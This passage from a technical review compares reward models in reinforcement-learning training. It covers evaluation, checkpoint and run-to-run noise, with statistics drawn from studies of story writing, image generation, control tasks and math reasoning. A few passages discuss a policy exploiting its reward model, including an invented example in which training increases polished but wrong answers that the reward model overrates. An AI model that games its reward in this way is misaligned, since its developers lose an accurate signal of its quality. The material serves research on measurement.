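Results from a second evaluator supported the direct reward models much less strongly. Raychev and colleagues took the peak checkpoints from two settings and had a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories for 40 prompts in each. The direct reward model's policy won 17 of 40 comparisons when the reward models had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The combined win rate was 52.5% (42 of 80), with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

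Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the interval includes both a modest advantage and a modest disadvantage. But it suggests that any advantage is smaller than the gold model's ratings imply. The gold model's Elo gaps in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or 60 wins out of 80 combined. Both rates are above the upper ends of the second evaluator's intervals, which are 57.8% and 75.8%. Some of the shortfall could come from inflated peak ratings or from noise in the second evaluator, which judged each pair only once and in only one order. The rest would mean that the two evaluators use different criteria to judge stories.

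The policy's stories give some reason to doubt the gold model. When the policy and reward model each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct reward model's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold model was trained on varied stories written by people, and its 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on such stories. Nobody has measured its agreement with people on stories like the policy's.

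Raychev and colleagues raise the more specific possibility that shared preferences give the direct reward models an advantage unrelated to quality. The gold model is also direct and comes from the same model family as the reward models. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned models might revert to the preferences of the models they were built from, and the gold model and the direct reward models might have those preferences in common. One test would be to compare the gold model's judgments with those of the original 32-billion-parameter model on human-written stories and on stories from early and late checkpoints. Growing agreement on late checkpoints would support this explanation. Without such a test, a reversal in gold ratings late in training could reflect a change in how the gold model judges as well as a change in the policies.

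### Stopping the reward model's own training early

The most accurate checkpoint of a reward model does not always train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model every 50 steps of its own training and used each version to train a policy. Static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 71.5% at step 200, 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. But the step-250 version produced a policy with higher gold ratings than the step-300 version did.

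The surviving record of this experiment is a chart of fitted curves, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The policies also trained on 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main experiment, so the runs were roughly half as long. They probably ended before step 320, where the policy of the fully trained reasoning reward model peaked in the main experiment. The step-300 version may therefore have been a worse reward model, or its policy may only have learned more slowly and would have caught up with more training.

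### Repeated evaluations of image generators

Generating new answers from a trained policy takes much less computation than training it again. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with policies that generate images from written prompts. Ban and colleagues trained two openly available generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, each with several reward models. Three of these, PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward, already existed and had learned from people's choices between images. Ban and colleagues added a checklist reward. A language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a cat and whether the cat is red, and a second model answers them from the image. The reward is the share of questions answered yes. If there is no cat, the question about its colour automatically counts as a no.

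Every 50 steps, the reward models themselves scored the policies on held-out prompts. After 1,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion with HPSv3, the HPSv3 score had risen by 33% and the checklist score had fallen by about 14%. Training with the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but did not raise the PickScore or HPSv3 scores. At the end of these runs, a developer would prefer the checklist if they care about following the prompt, or HPSv3 if they trust its score.

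The checklist scores of policies trained on human preferences stopped improving early, and some fell below their starting level, while their PickScore ratings kept rising. Training on PickScore and the checklist together kept improving both scores. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the checklist score by 10.5% in 1,250 steps, compared with 6.8% from training on the checklist alone. Both figures come from the same step, so the combination may allow a higher maximum score or may only have trained the policy faster.

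Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, as an independent judge. It compared images from two policies on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The policy trained on the combination of reward models beat every policy trained on a single one. Training on PickScore alone improved Stable Diffusion slightly, winning 52.2% of comparisons with the original model, while training on HPSv3 or ImageReward alone made it worse, with win rates of 32.9% and 32.8%.

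Ban and colleagues then generated all the images again with two more random seeds and repeated the comparisons. The policies ranked in the same order in all three rounds, and the standard deviation of each policy's average win rate was at most 0.91 percentage points for Stable Diffusion and 1.17 for FLUX.1-dev. Only the images changed between rounds, while the trained policies, the prompts and the evaluator stayed the same. The stability across seeds that they describe therefore shows that noise from image generation was small compared with most of the differences between policies. It does not show what a second training run would have produced.

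It also does not show that the order held throughout training. Gemini judged the Stable Diffusion policies at step 1,000, whereas the curves over earlier steps use only the reward models' own scores. If Gemini would have reversed the order at, say, step 300, neither set of results would show it.

The starting policy affected how the reward models compared, as in the language-model experiments of Razin and colleagues. On a separate set of 310 difficult prompts, the Stable Diffusion policy trained with HPSv3 met 28.1% of the checklist's requirements, compared with 35.3% for the one trained with PickScore. With FLUX.1-dev, the scores were almost equal, at 46.8% and 46.3%. Only the Stable Diffusion runs had a KL penalty, so the starting policy may not be the whole explanation.

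Human votes matched Gemini's judgments on the main result but less clearly on the rest. In 1,899 votes on the Stable Diffusion policies, the combination of PickScore and the checklist won 64.1% of the time and beat each of its six opponents. In Gemini's comparisons, the combination won 77.3% of the time against HPSv3 and 71.7% against a mixture of four existing reward models, which makes HPSv3 the weaker opponent. In the human votes it won 63.0% against HPSv3 and 70.2% against the mixture, which reverses the order, but this reversal is uncertain because the two comparisons received only 189 and 242 votes. Even so, an order that stays the same over three rounds of new images may change with a different evaluator.

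### Repeated runs in control tasks

Measuring run-to-run noise requires training several policies per reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) did so in four simulated control tasks. The policy moves a jointed body in three of them (HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d) and merges a car into motorway traffic in the fourth.

The two reward models in each task differed in how they learned from comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry model learns only which of two behaviours was better. ResponseRank also uses the relative strength of preferences. It sorts comparisons into small groups, ranks each group by a signal of preference strength, and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to higher-ranked comparisons. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the control tasks, each group had 16 comparisons, ranked by the true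 difference in reward between the two behaviours, which is cleaner information than people would provide.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained each reward model on 4,000 comparisons, with another 1,000 for validation, and averaged the results over five runs per configuration. ResponseRank generally gave more accurate reward models and better policies. They caution that the experiments were small and the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

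The simulator computes the exact true reward in these tasks, so the results avoid the gold-model bias that complicates the story-writing results. The differences were still uncertain after five runs per reward model, which suggests that variation between runs was large compared with the benefit of the better method. Raychev and colleagues had only one run per reward model in each setting.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one of the imperfect reward models had an early lead over the reference evaluator's own scores. This is better evidence of a real change in ranking than the two neighbouring checkpoints in the story-writing experiment, because it comes from several runs measured over a longer stretch of training.

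Retraining the reward model also adds variation. In a separate experiment on written answers, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 reward models with ResponseRank and 30 with Bradley–Terry, varying the random seed and the data split. They used agreement among four annotators to indicate how strong each preference was. On Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 benchmark, ResponseRank averaged 55.6% and Bradley–Terry 52.6%, with standard deviations across models of 2.3 and 2.7 points. With 30 models each, the difference in averages is clear. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Bradley–Terry model would beat a randomly chosen ResponseRank model about one time in five.

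The best time to stop training a reward model also depended on the test set. On held-out data like their training data, the Bradley–Terry models scored 74.2% after two passes and 70.9% after three. On RewardBench 2, the third pass appeared to help slightly, raising the average from 51.1% to 52.6%. The reasoning reward models that Raychev and colleagues saved at steps 250 and 300 came from a single training run, so another run might have produced its best version for training policies at a different step.

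## Both reward models scored on answers from successive checkpoints

A scoring comparison needs only one training run, and it can show whether the order of two reward models changes during that run.

### Running the comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher trains a policy and, at several checkpoints, has it write a group of answers (say, eight) to every prompt in a fixed set.
2. The reference evaluator labels every answer.
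3. Both reward models, with their weights frozen, score every answer.
4. The researcher calculates how well each reward model's scores match the labels at each checkpoint, and plots the results against the training step.

The prompts should be the same at every checkpoint. Reusing answers saved during training takes less compute than generating new ones, but each training step has different prompts, and a batch of hard prompts can look like a decline in the reward model.

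The match between scores and labels has several parts, and two reward models can rank differently on each:

- Pooled accuracy is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, even if they answer different prompts. Researchers often call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.
- Within-prompt ranking is the same probability for two answers to the same prompt.
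- Calibration is how closely scores match the actual frequency of correct answers. If a reward model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. This applies only to reward models that output probabilities.

Within-prompt ranking matters most for algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces an answer based on how far its score exceeds the average for its group, the set of answers sampled for the same prompt. Suppose a policy solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and a reward model gives every answer to the easy prompt 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.2. The reward model is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled accuracy is 0.85, counting ties as half. But all the answers in each group have the same score, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

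### Why the order can change

Training may lead the policy to write kinds of answers that neither reward model has seen before. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Levine and colleagues replaced some words in the answers with random ones, which lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. A trained policy does not write random words, so this shows only that accuracy is sensitive to the form of the answers. The survey also describes a more relevant experiment, in which Lin and colleagues tested reward models on answers from an unfamiliar policy. Reward models derived from a DPO-trained model's own probabilities lost more accuracy than those trained separately. If two reward models lose different amounts of accuracy on new answers, their ranking can change.

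Answers also become more alike in quality as the policy stops making its worst mistakes, which makes them harder to rank. Under the formula derived from the work of Wen and colleagues, halving the spread in quality lowers accuracy from 75% to 65% if the noise in the scores stays the same. This alone would not change which reward model is more accurate. For that to happen, the two must also differ in which levels of quality they separate well.

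The third cause is selection. If reward model A scores a certain kind of wrong answer too high, training with A makes that kind of answer increasingly common at later checkpoints. It does not similarly increase the wrong answers that reward model B scores too high, unless A scores them too high as well. Answers from A's run are therefore a harder test for A than for B. Even if the two were equally good overall, each could look worse than the other on answers from its own run.

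In this invented example, wrong answers are either plainly wrong or wrong but polished. Reward model A ranks a correct answer above a plainly wrong one 95% of the time, but above a polished wrong one only 40% of the time. For reward model B, the figures are 85% and 70%. The policy trains with A.

| Step | Polished share of wrong answers | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
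| 100 | 15% | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 200 | 25% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 300 | 45% | 70.3% | 78.3% |
| 400 | 70% | 56.5% | 74.5% |

Neither reward model changes during the run, but their ranking reverses once polished answers make up more than a quarter of all wrong answers. On a fixed test set built from the starting policy's answers, A would lead by six points and the reversal would not show up.

If a policy trained with B wrote fewer polished answers, so that they made up only 20% of its wrong answers at step 400, A would still lead on that policy's answers, by 84% to 82%. The ranking of the two reward models would then reverse on answers from one run but not the other, so a researcher who has both runs should score both sets of answers and report the results separately.

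### Two frozen reward models measured throughout training

Agnihotri and Kapoor came close to this design in their mathematics experiment. They calibrated each reward model once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze the calibration. Each 100-step run produced 25,600 answers, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The training program checked every answer against the answer key but did not use the result for training. Both runs used the same prompts in the same order.

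The reward model with a specially trained output layer, called a decision model, was better calibrated than the one that reads the probability of the next word. Its average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141. It was also better at ranking answers within a group. In groups with exactly one correct answer out of eight, it gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other reward model and 12.5% for random guessing.

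These figures combine all 100 steps, so they could hide a change in the models' ranking during the run. The gap between a reward model's average score and the share of correct answers is reported step by step. This gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for the decision model and between −0.09 and −0.13 for the other reward model, so the decision model was better by this measure throughout the run.

If the policy had been exploiting the decision model, the model's gap would probably have risen, so the flat gap is reasonable evidence that the policy did not exploit it within 100 steps. But an average can stay flat while ranking gets worse, if higher scores for wrong answers cancel out lower scores for correct ones. The gap also matters little to GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes any error that is the same for every answer in the group.

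Each reward model apparently scored only answers from its own run, and answer lengths differed between the runs. By step 100, the policy trained with the decision model averaged 1,056 tokens (word fragments) per answer on MATH500, and the other policy averaged 856. A reward model's own run should be the harder test for it. The decision model had the better results on its own run, but the other reward model was also tested on its own run.

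In one test, Agnihotri and Kapoor gave both reward models the same 4,451 answers to hard problems and asked them to find the first wrong step in each. The decision model separated correct from incorrect solutions better, with a pooled accuracy of 0.781 against 0.698. This supports the same ranking, but the test used a different question from the one used for the rewards in the main experiment, and it did not follow the reward models over training.

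In a separate 50-step run, the choice of prompts affected calibration more than the stage of training did. This run used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model's probabilities had been slightly too low in the main experiment, but here they averaged 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10%. A training schedule that moves from easy to hard problems could therefore make a reward model appear to get worse even if the policy did not change.

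The decision model was the better scorer, but this did not clearly improve the policy trained with it, whose lead at step 100 was within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation is that in 57% of groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, which left nothing useful to rank. Better ranking could help only in the remaining 43%, or about 1,400 of the 3,200 groups in a run. As a policy improves, more of its groups become entirely correct, so a reward model's ranking advantage could stay the same but help in fewer groups.

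### Which errors matter for training

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on the policy's true quality:

- Harmful errors include giving a bad answer a higher score than the best answer. Even a middling score for a bad answer can slow training, if the policy gives that answer more often than the best one.
- Benign errors include, besides those on rare answers, wrong scores that are below the policy's average score, since training generally makes those answers less likely anyway. This does little damage unless the answer was one of the best.
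- Beneficial errors give a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one. This can stop the policy from settling on the mediocre answer.

The same error can change class during a run. As the policy's average score rises, an overrated answer that once scored above the average can fall below it, and training then stops increasing that answer's probability.

Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average score for that prompt. For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the comparison is an error under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy. They also tried giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to generate,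 but this did not help consistently.

To test these measures, they trained each of four starting policies three times with each of 13 reward models, for 156 runs. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the reference evaluator. They measured the reward models' accuracy on pairs of answers to 500 of the training prompts and on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM supplied the preferences for both sets, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the prompts and answers.

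The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the policy's average improvement, calculated from the rounded results that Shang and colleagues published. The percentages in brackets show how much of the best available improvement a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score on that measure.

| Starting policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
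|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 (26%) | 0.3 (0%) | −0.2 (28%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 (18%) | 0.4 (0%) | −0.4 (24%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 (16%) | −0.2 (22%) | −0.9 (25%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 (3%) | 0.3 (3%) | 0.2 (6%) |

For every policy, RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome worse than the training prompts did, and the training prompts did not predict it well either. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±0.56 to be clearly different from zero, and only the −0.9 for OLMo passes that threshold. Six of the 13 also come from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2, so they are not independent.

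A single accuracy figure can hide large differences in how a reward model affects different policies. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, slightly better than the median. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it improved the larger Llama policy the least and made the smaller Llama and Qwen policies much worse. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained version of the smaller Llama to the original less than 1% of the time. A developer relying on RewardBench 2, where this reward model came second to last, would have avoided it, which was the right choice for three of the policies but the wrong one for OLMo.

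Shang and colleagues measured accuracy once, on fixed pairs of answers, so their results do not show when the smaller Llama policy began to decline or whether the reward model's accuracy fell during that decline. Scoring stored answers from successive checkpoints could show both. Researchers could also recalculate harm-aware accuracy at each checkpoint, because it depends on the current policy's average score.

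### Better scoring and better training

Even if reward model B scores answers from step 400 more accurately than A, training from step 400 with B may not produce a better policy. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, which affects learning speed. It also doesn't account for which errors are useful.

In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the policy chooses among five answers: one with a true quality of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and three bad ones with −1. In one version, it starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50%. Training on the true qualities initially concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, where it stalls. Training on scores that wrongly rate the mediocre answer at −1 moves the policy directly to the best answer. Yet the faulty scores have an accuracy of only 59% on pairs of answers drawn from the starting policy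 (counting ties as half), compared with 100% for the true qualities.

This result depends on how similar the answers are. If the mediocre answer is similar enough to the best one, making it less likely can also keep the best one from becoming more likely, and the error then hurts training instead of helping it. A scoring comparison would give the same accuracy in both cases.

The same scores can also lead to opposite outcomes in real language models. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 policy to satisfy two formatting constraints, one of which it initially met much less often than the other. When the reward gave half credit for each constraint, the policy could learn only the easier one. When the reward gave credit only for meeting both, it was equally accurate in every run, but the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest,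 depending on whether it happened to produce enough fully correct answers.

A crossing in a scoring comparison is therefore a reason to test whether switching reward models at that point would help. The direct test is to continue training from the same checkpoint several times with each reward model and compare the resulting policies.

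## Measurements of noise between evaluations, checkpoints and runs

A reversal between two checkpoints is evidence of a crossing only if it is large compared with the noise in the scores. Evaluation noise is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can evaluate the same checkpoint again. Measuring checkpoint noise requires a series of saved checkpoints, and each new measurement of run-to-run noise requires another training run.

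### The two parts of evaluation noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides evaluation noise into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and prediction noise from which answers the model happens to sample. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and these probabilities average p. If it answers each question once, the variance per question is

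p(1 − p) = average of (p_i − p)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first term on the right is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. Dividing the total by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its error.

A model with a 50% chance of solving each question has only prediction noise, while a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has only data noise. Both have a variance of 0.25 per question, but sampling more answers to each question reduces the noise only for the first model.

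Comparing two policies on the same questions reduces data noise. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive if the policies tend to solve the same questions. Wang gives approximate figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. "Unpaired" means that the analysis ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems.

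| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different parts of the noise. Averaging removes most of the prediction noise, which pairing cannot cancel because the two models sample their answers independently. Pairing then cancels much of the remaining noise, which is mainly data noise.

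Wang measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as a single model's score when each model answers each question once. For a score of 75% on the 500 problems of MATH500, that standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points.

Both gaps that Agnihotri and Kapoor measured between their two policies on this test were smaller than that. But they apparently averaged several answers per problem, which lowered their standard error at step 100 to about 0.9.

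Wang explains the rule by assuming that the probabilities p_i follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. The prediction variance is then p(1 − p)/2 for each model, and the variances of two models of similar ability add up to p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance.

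The relative size of data noise and prediction noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total noise hardly changed. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

All of Wang's tests mark answers as right or wrong. When people or a gold model judge the answers, as in the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, inconsistent judgments add noise that these figures do not include.

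### Repeated evaluations of one checkpoint

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies by reinforcement learning to fix software bugs and solve mathematics problems, and averaged each checkpoint's score over eight evaluations. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) evaluated checkpoints with three random seeds, sampling 32 answers per problem with each seed. Both studies kept the problems fixed, so the standard deviations below contain only prediction noise.

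| Test | Problems | Answers per problem in one evaluation | Policy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | 1 | Qwen3, 14B | 0.8–1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | Qwen3, 32B | 0.5–1.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 1 | Qwen3, 4B | 4.2–5.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 1 | Qwen3, 8B | 3.5–5.1 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 83 | 32 | Qwen3, 4B | 0.2–0.8 |
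| AIME 2024 | 30 | 32 | Qwen3, 4B | 0.7–1.2 |

The two studies agree well. Averaging over 32 answers should divide the standard deviation by √32, or about 5.7, which would reduce the 4.2–5.6 points on AIME 2025 to 0.7–1.0. Gkountouras and colleagues measured 0.7–1.2 points on AIME 2024, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. Wang's Beta formula predicts 1.4 points of noise for the 14B policy on SWE-bench Verified and 6.1 for the 4B policy on AIME 2025, slightly more than Zhu and colleagues found.

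A standard deviation calculated from three evaluations is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about half to six times the calculated value. Wang recommends measuring how much the answers to each question vary and averaging over the questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the variance of this noise estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the five overall scores. The method needs no extra evaluations if the researcher has kept the result for every answer.

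With enough sampled answers per problem, data noise becomes the main source of uncertainty. On AIME 2024, the policy that Gkountouras and colleagues trained beat its starting policy by 12.1 points. They resampled the 30 problems and got a 95% interval of 5.3 to 19.8 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.7 points. The prediction noise in the two scores combined was only about 1.5 points, so most of the uncertainty came from having so few problems.

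The choice of checkpoint can matter much more than evaluation noise. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where the policy's attempts start, using the same reward for both. With the 32B policy, their new method led by 5.4 points at step 290 (42.2% to 36.8%), but the standard method reached 42.6% at step 410, so the two methods' peaks were almost equal. Averages of eight evaluations have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4 points here, so prediction noise cannot explain why comparing peaks removes the lead.

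### Three rewards that changed places

Gkountouras and colleagues also trained the 4B policy with several rewards that depend on agreement among the policy's own answers instead of an answer key. EMPO rewards the policy for giving more consistent answers. SCRL rewards the majority answer only if agreement is strong, and also penalizes some minority answers. TTRL-Guard gives less weight to the majority answer where it seems unreliable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 83 AMC problems.

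| Reward | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO | 68.2 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| SCRL | 69.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| TTRL-Guard | 68.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 |

SCRL had the highest score at step 20, 0.5 points above TTRL-Guard. TTRL-Guard had the highest at step 40, 1.2 points above SCRL, and SCRL led again at step 60, 0.5 points above TTRL-Guard. Scores of other checkpoints evaluated on these problems had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points. If these scores vary as much, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points, so prediction noise alone could have produced both changes of leader.

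EMPO came last at all three checkpoints. This result is more consistent, but all three scores come from the same run, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The training programs also differed, so any real difference may not be due to the rewards alone.

### What a training curve leaves out

A training curve plots the score at successive checkpoints, usually on the same questions. Its fluctuations reflect prediction noise and checkpoint noise but not data noise. Two curves can therefore stay apart for an entire run simply because the test questions happen to suit one of the policies.

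In an example Wang gives from reinforcement learning for software engineering, two runs started from the same checkpoint, and run B scored higher than run A on SWE-bench Verified at every later step. Wang tested this lead by resampling the 500 questions. The lead was not significant when the questions were resampled separately for each run. When both runs used the same resampled questions, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

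This gain is about what we would expect from averaging out prediction noise. Wang estimates that the data noise in this comparison was about one-sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging five results should then reduce the standard error by a factor of 2.1 and increase the lead from 1.7 to 3.6 standard errors. The calculation treats the two trained policies as fixed, so it does not show whether B's method would win again with another seed.

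Data noise affects the measured size of a lead more than the measured change in it. If the test favours A's policy by two points, A's measured lead is about two points too high at both step 200 and step 400, and the error largely cancels when one lead is subtracted from the other. A researcher can therefore use a fixed test to measure precisely that a lead shrank by three points. But if A's true lead fell from five points to two, a test that favours B by three points would show it falling from two to minus one, which looks like a crossing. To establish a crossing, a researcher needs enough questions to measure the lead itself as well as its change.

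### Why neighbouring checkpoints differ

Each training step uses a random batch of data, so the network's weights keep moving slightly even after average quality has stopped improving. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, showed that these small movements can have large effects. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on random batches.) They trained networks to copy an expert controller that makes a simulated two-legged body walk. The training loss measures how far the network's next action is from the expert's. The reward measures how well the body walks over 1,000 actions, each of which affects the situation the network faces next.

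The loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung sharply, even between consecutive updates. When Block and colleagues then moved one checkpoint's weights by small amounts in two directions, the loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped up and down.

Small errors can have this effect because they compound. A deviation that grows by 1% per action is 2.7 times as large after 100 actions and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Block and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss from small errors is proportional to the square of their size, while the lost reward grows exponentially with the number of actions.

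The experiments used as easy a task as possible to rule out other causes. The simulator and the expert had no randomness, the network was the same type as the expert's, and there was plenty of data. The swings persisted even with fresh data at every step. Changing the network's size or adding regularization did not stop them, but lowering the learning rate or using larger batches did, although both slowed training.

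The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

average_new = (1 − γ) · average_old + γ · current weights,

where γ is a small number. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around a good solution. If the reward drops steeply a short distance away, some checkpoints fall over the edge while the average stays inside it. This reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried and never reduced performance.

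They also found the effect in a small language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In one story, a boy and his dog find a ball. After 15,035 updates, the model wrote that they fought over it. One update later, it wrote that they shared it, and after 15,040 updates they fought again. The model always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

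Block and colleagues measured how much the texts differed, not whether they got better or worse. Over a thousand prompts, many such changes would cancel out in the average score. They also report that the effect seems weaker in online reinforcement learning, based on a small informal test. A plausible reason is that the policy trains on situations that its own actions produce, so it practices recovering from its errors. Their results show how checkpoint noise can arise, but not how large it is when a language model is trained with a reward model.

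### The size of checkpoint noise in pretraining

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured variation between checkpoints during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For four OLMo 2 models, they evaluated the last 30 checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, and divided the standard deviation of the scores by their average.

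| Test | Approximate number of questions | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | over 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| AutoBencher (general knowledge) | 30,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

For a model that solves half the HumanEval problems, a relative standard deviation of 3.7% is 1.9 percentage points. The smallest model's relative standard deviation on MATH500 was 53.9%, partly because its average score was low and relative standard deviation is measured against that average.

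The figures include checkpoint noise and any variation from individual answers flipping between right and wrong. If the flips were independent, four times as many questions would halve the variation. Heineman and colleagues tested random subsets of several benchmarks and found diminishing returns from adding questions, which for some benchmarks began after about 1,000. A 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a test of school science, had less noise than the full AutoBencher set, which is 100 times larger. Some of the variation must therefore have affected many answers at once, as a real change in quality would.

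Whether noise matters also depends on how far apart the models are. Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models, divided by their average score. They then tested whether the ranking of small models trained on 25 different text collections would predict the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections. Neither signal nor noise predicted this well across benchmarks, but their ratio did, with an R² of 0.63. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for.)

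A finer score can improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. For 1-billion-parameter models, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. This score requires a known correct text, so it does not suit tasks such as story writing. Reinforcement learning may also improve a policy's answers without raising the probability it gives to a particular reference answer.

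### Averaging over checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues also averaged scores over each model's last few checkpoints. With all 30 tests combined into one score, this raised the share of pairs that small and large models ranked in the same order from 68.9% to 71.3%. In the results they list for 20 individual tests, averaging both the small and the large models' scores raised agreement on ten, lowered it on five and left it unchanged on five, with changes between −0.9 and +1.6 points. These results don't match their statement that all but two tests improved.

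A second test, by Heineman and colleagues, is closer to the question of which reward model leads. They checked whether the order of two partly trained models matched their order at the end of training. Smoothing each model's scores over earlier checkpoints improved the match at almost every step, compared with using a single checkpoint. However, the models differed in their training text, not their reward model. Smoothing also can't correct for anything but noise. If the models' true order changes later in training, smoothing the early scores makes the wrong prediction look more certain.

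Averaging checkpoints' scores gives a better estimate of how good a run's policies are around a certain step. Averaging their weights, as Block and colleagues did, creates a new policy, which may be better than any of the checkpoints that went into it. If the developer intends to deploy the averaged policy, that is the one to evaluate. Otherwise, its score may overstate how good the deployed policy will be.

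### Variation between runs

Gkountouras and colleagues repeated both the evaluation and the training, so the noise from each can be roughly compared. They trained the policy to imitate a frozen copy of itself instead of using reinforcement learning. The policy samples 32 answers to each problem, and the copy reads one of the answers that agree with the majority. The policy then learns to match the word probabilities that the copy produces after reading that answer.

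Three runs scored 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% on the AMC problems, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Repeated evaluations of one trained checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On AIME 2024, four runs scored 46.0%, 46.2%, 42.6% and 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for repeated evaluations.

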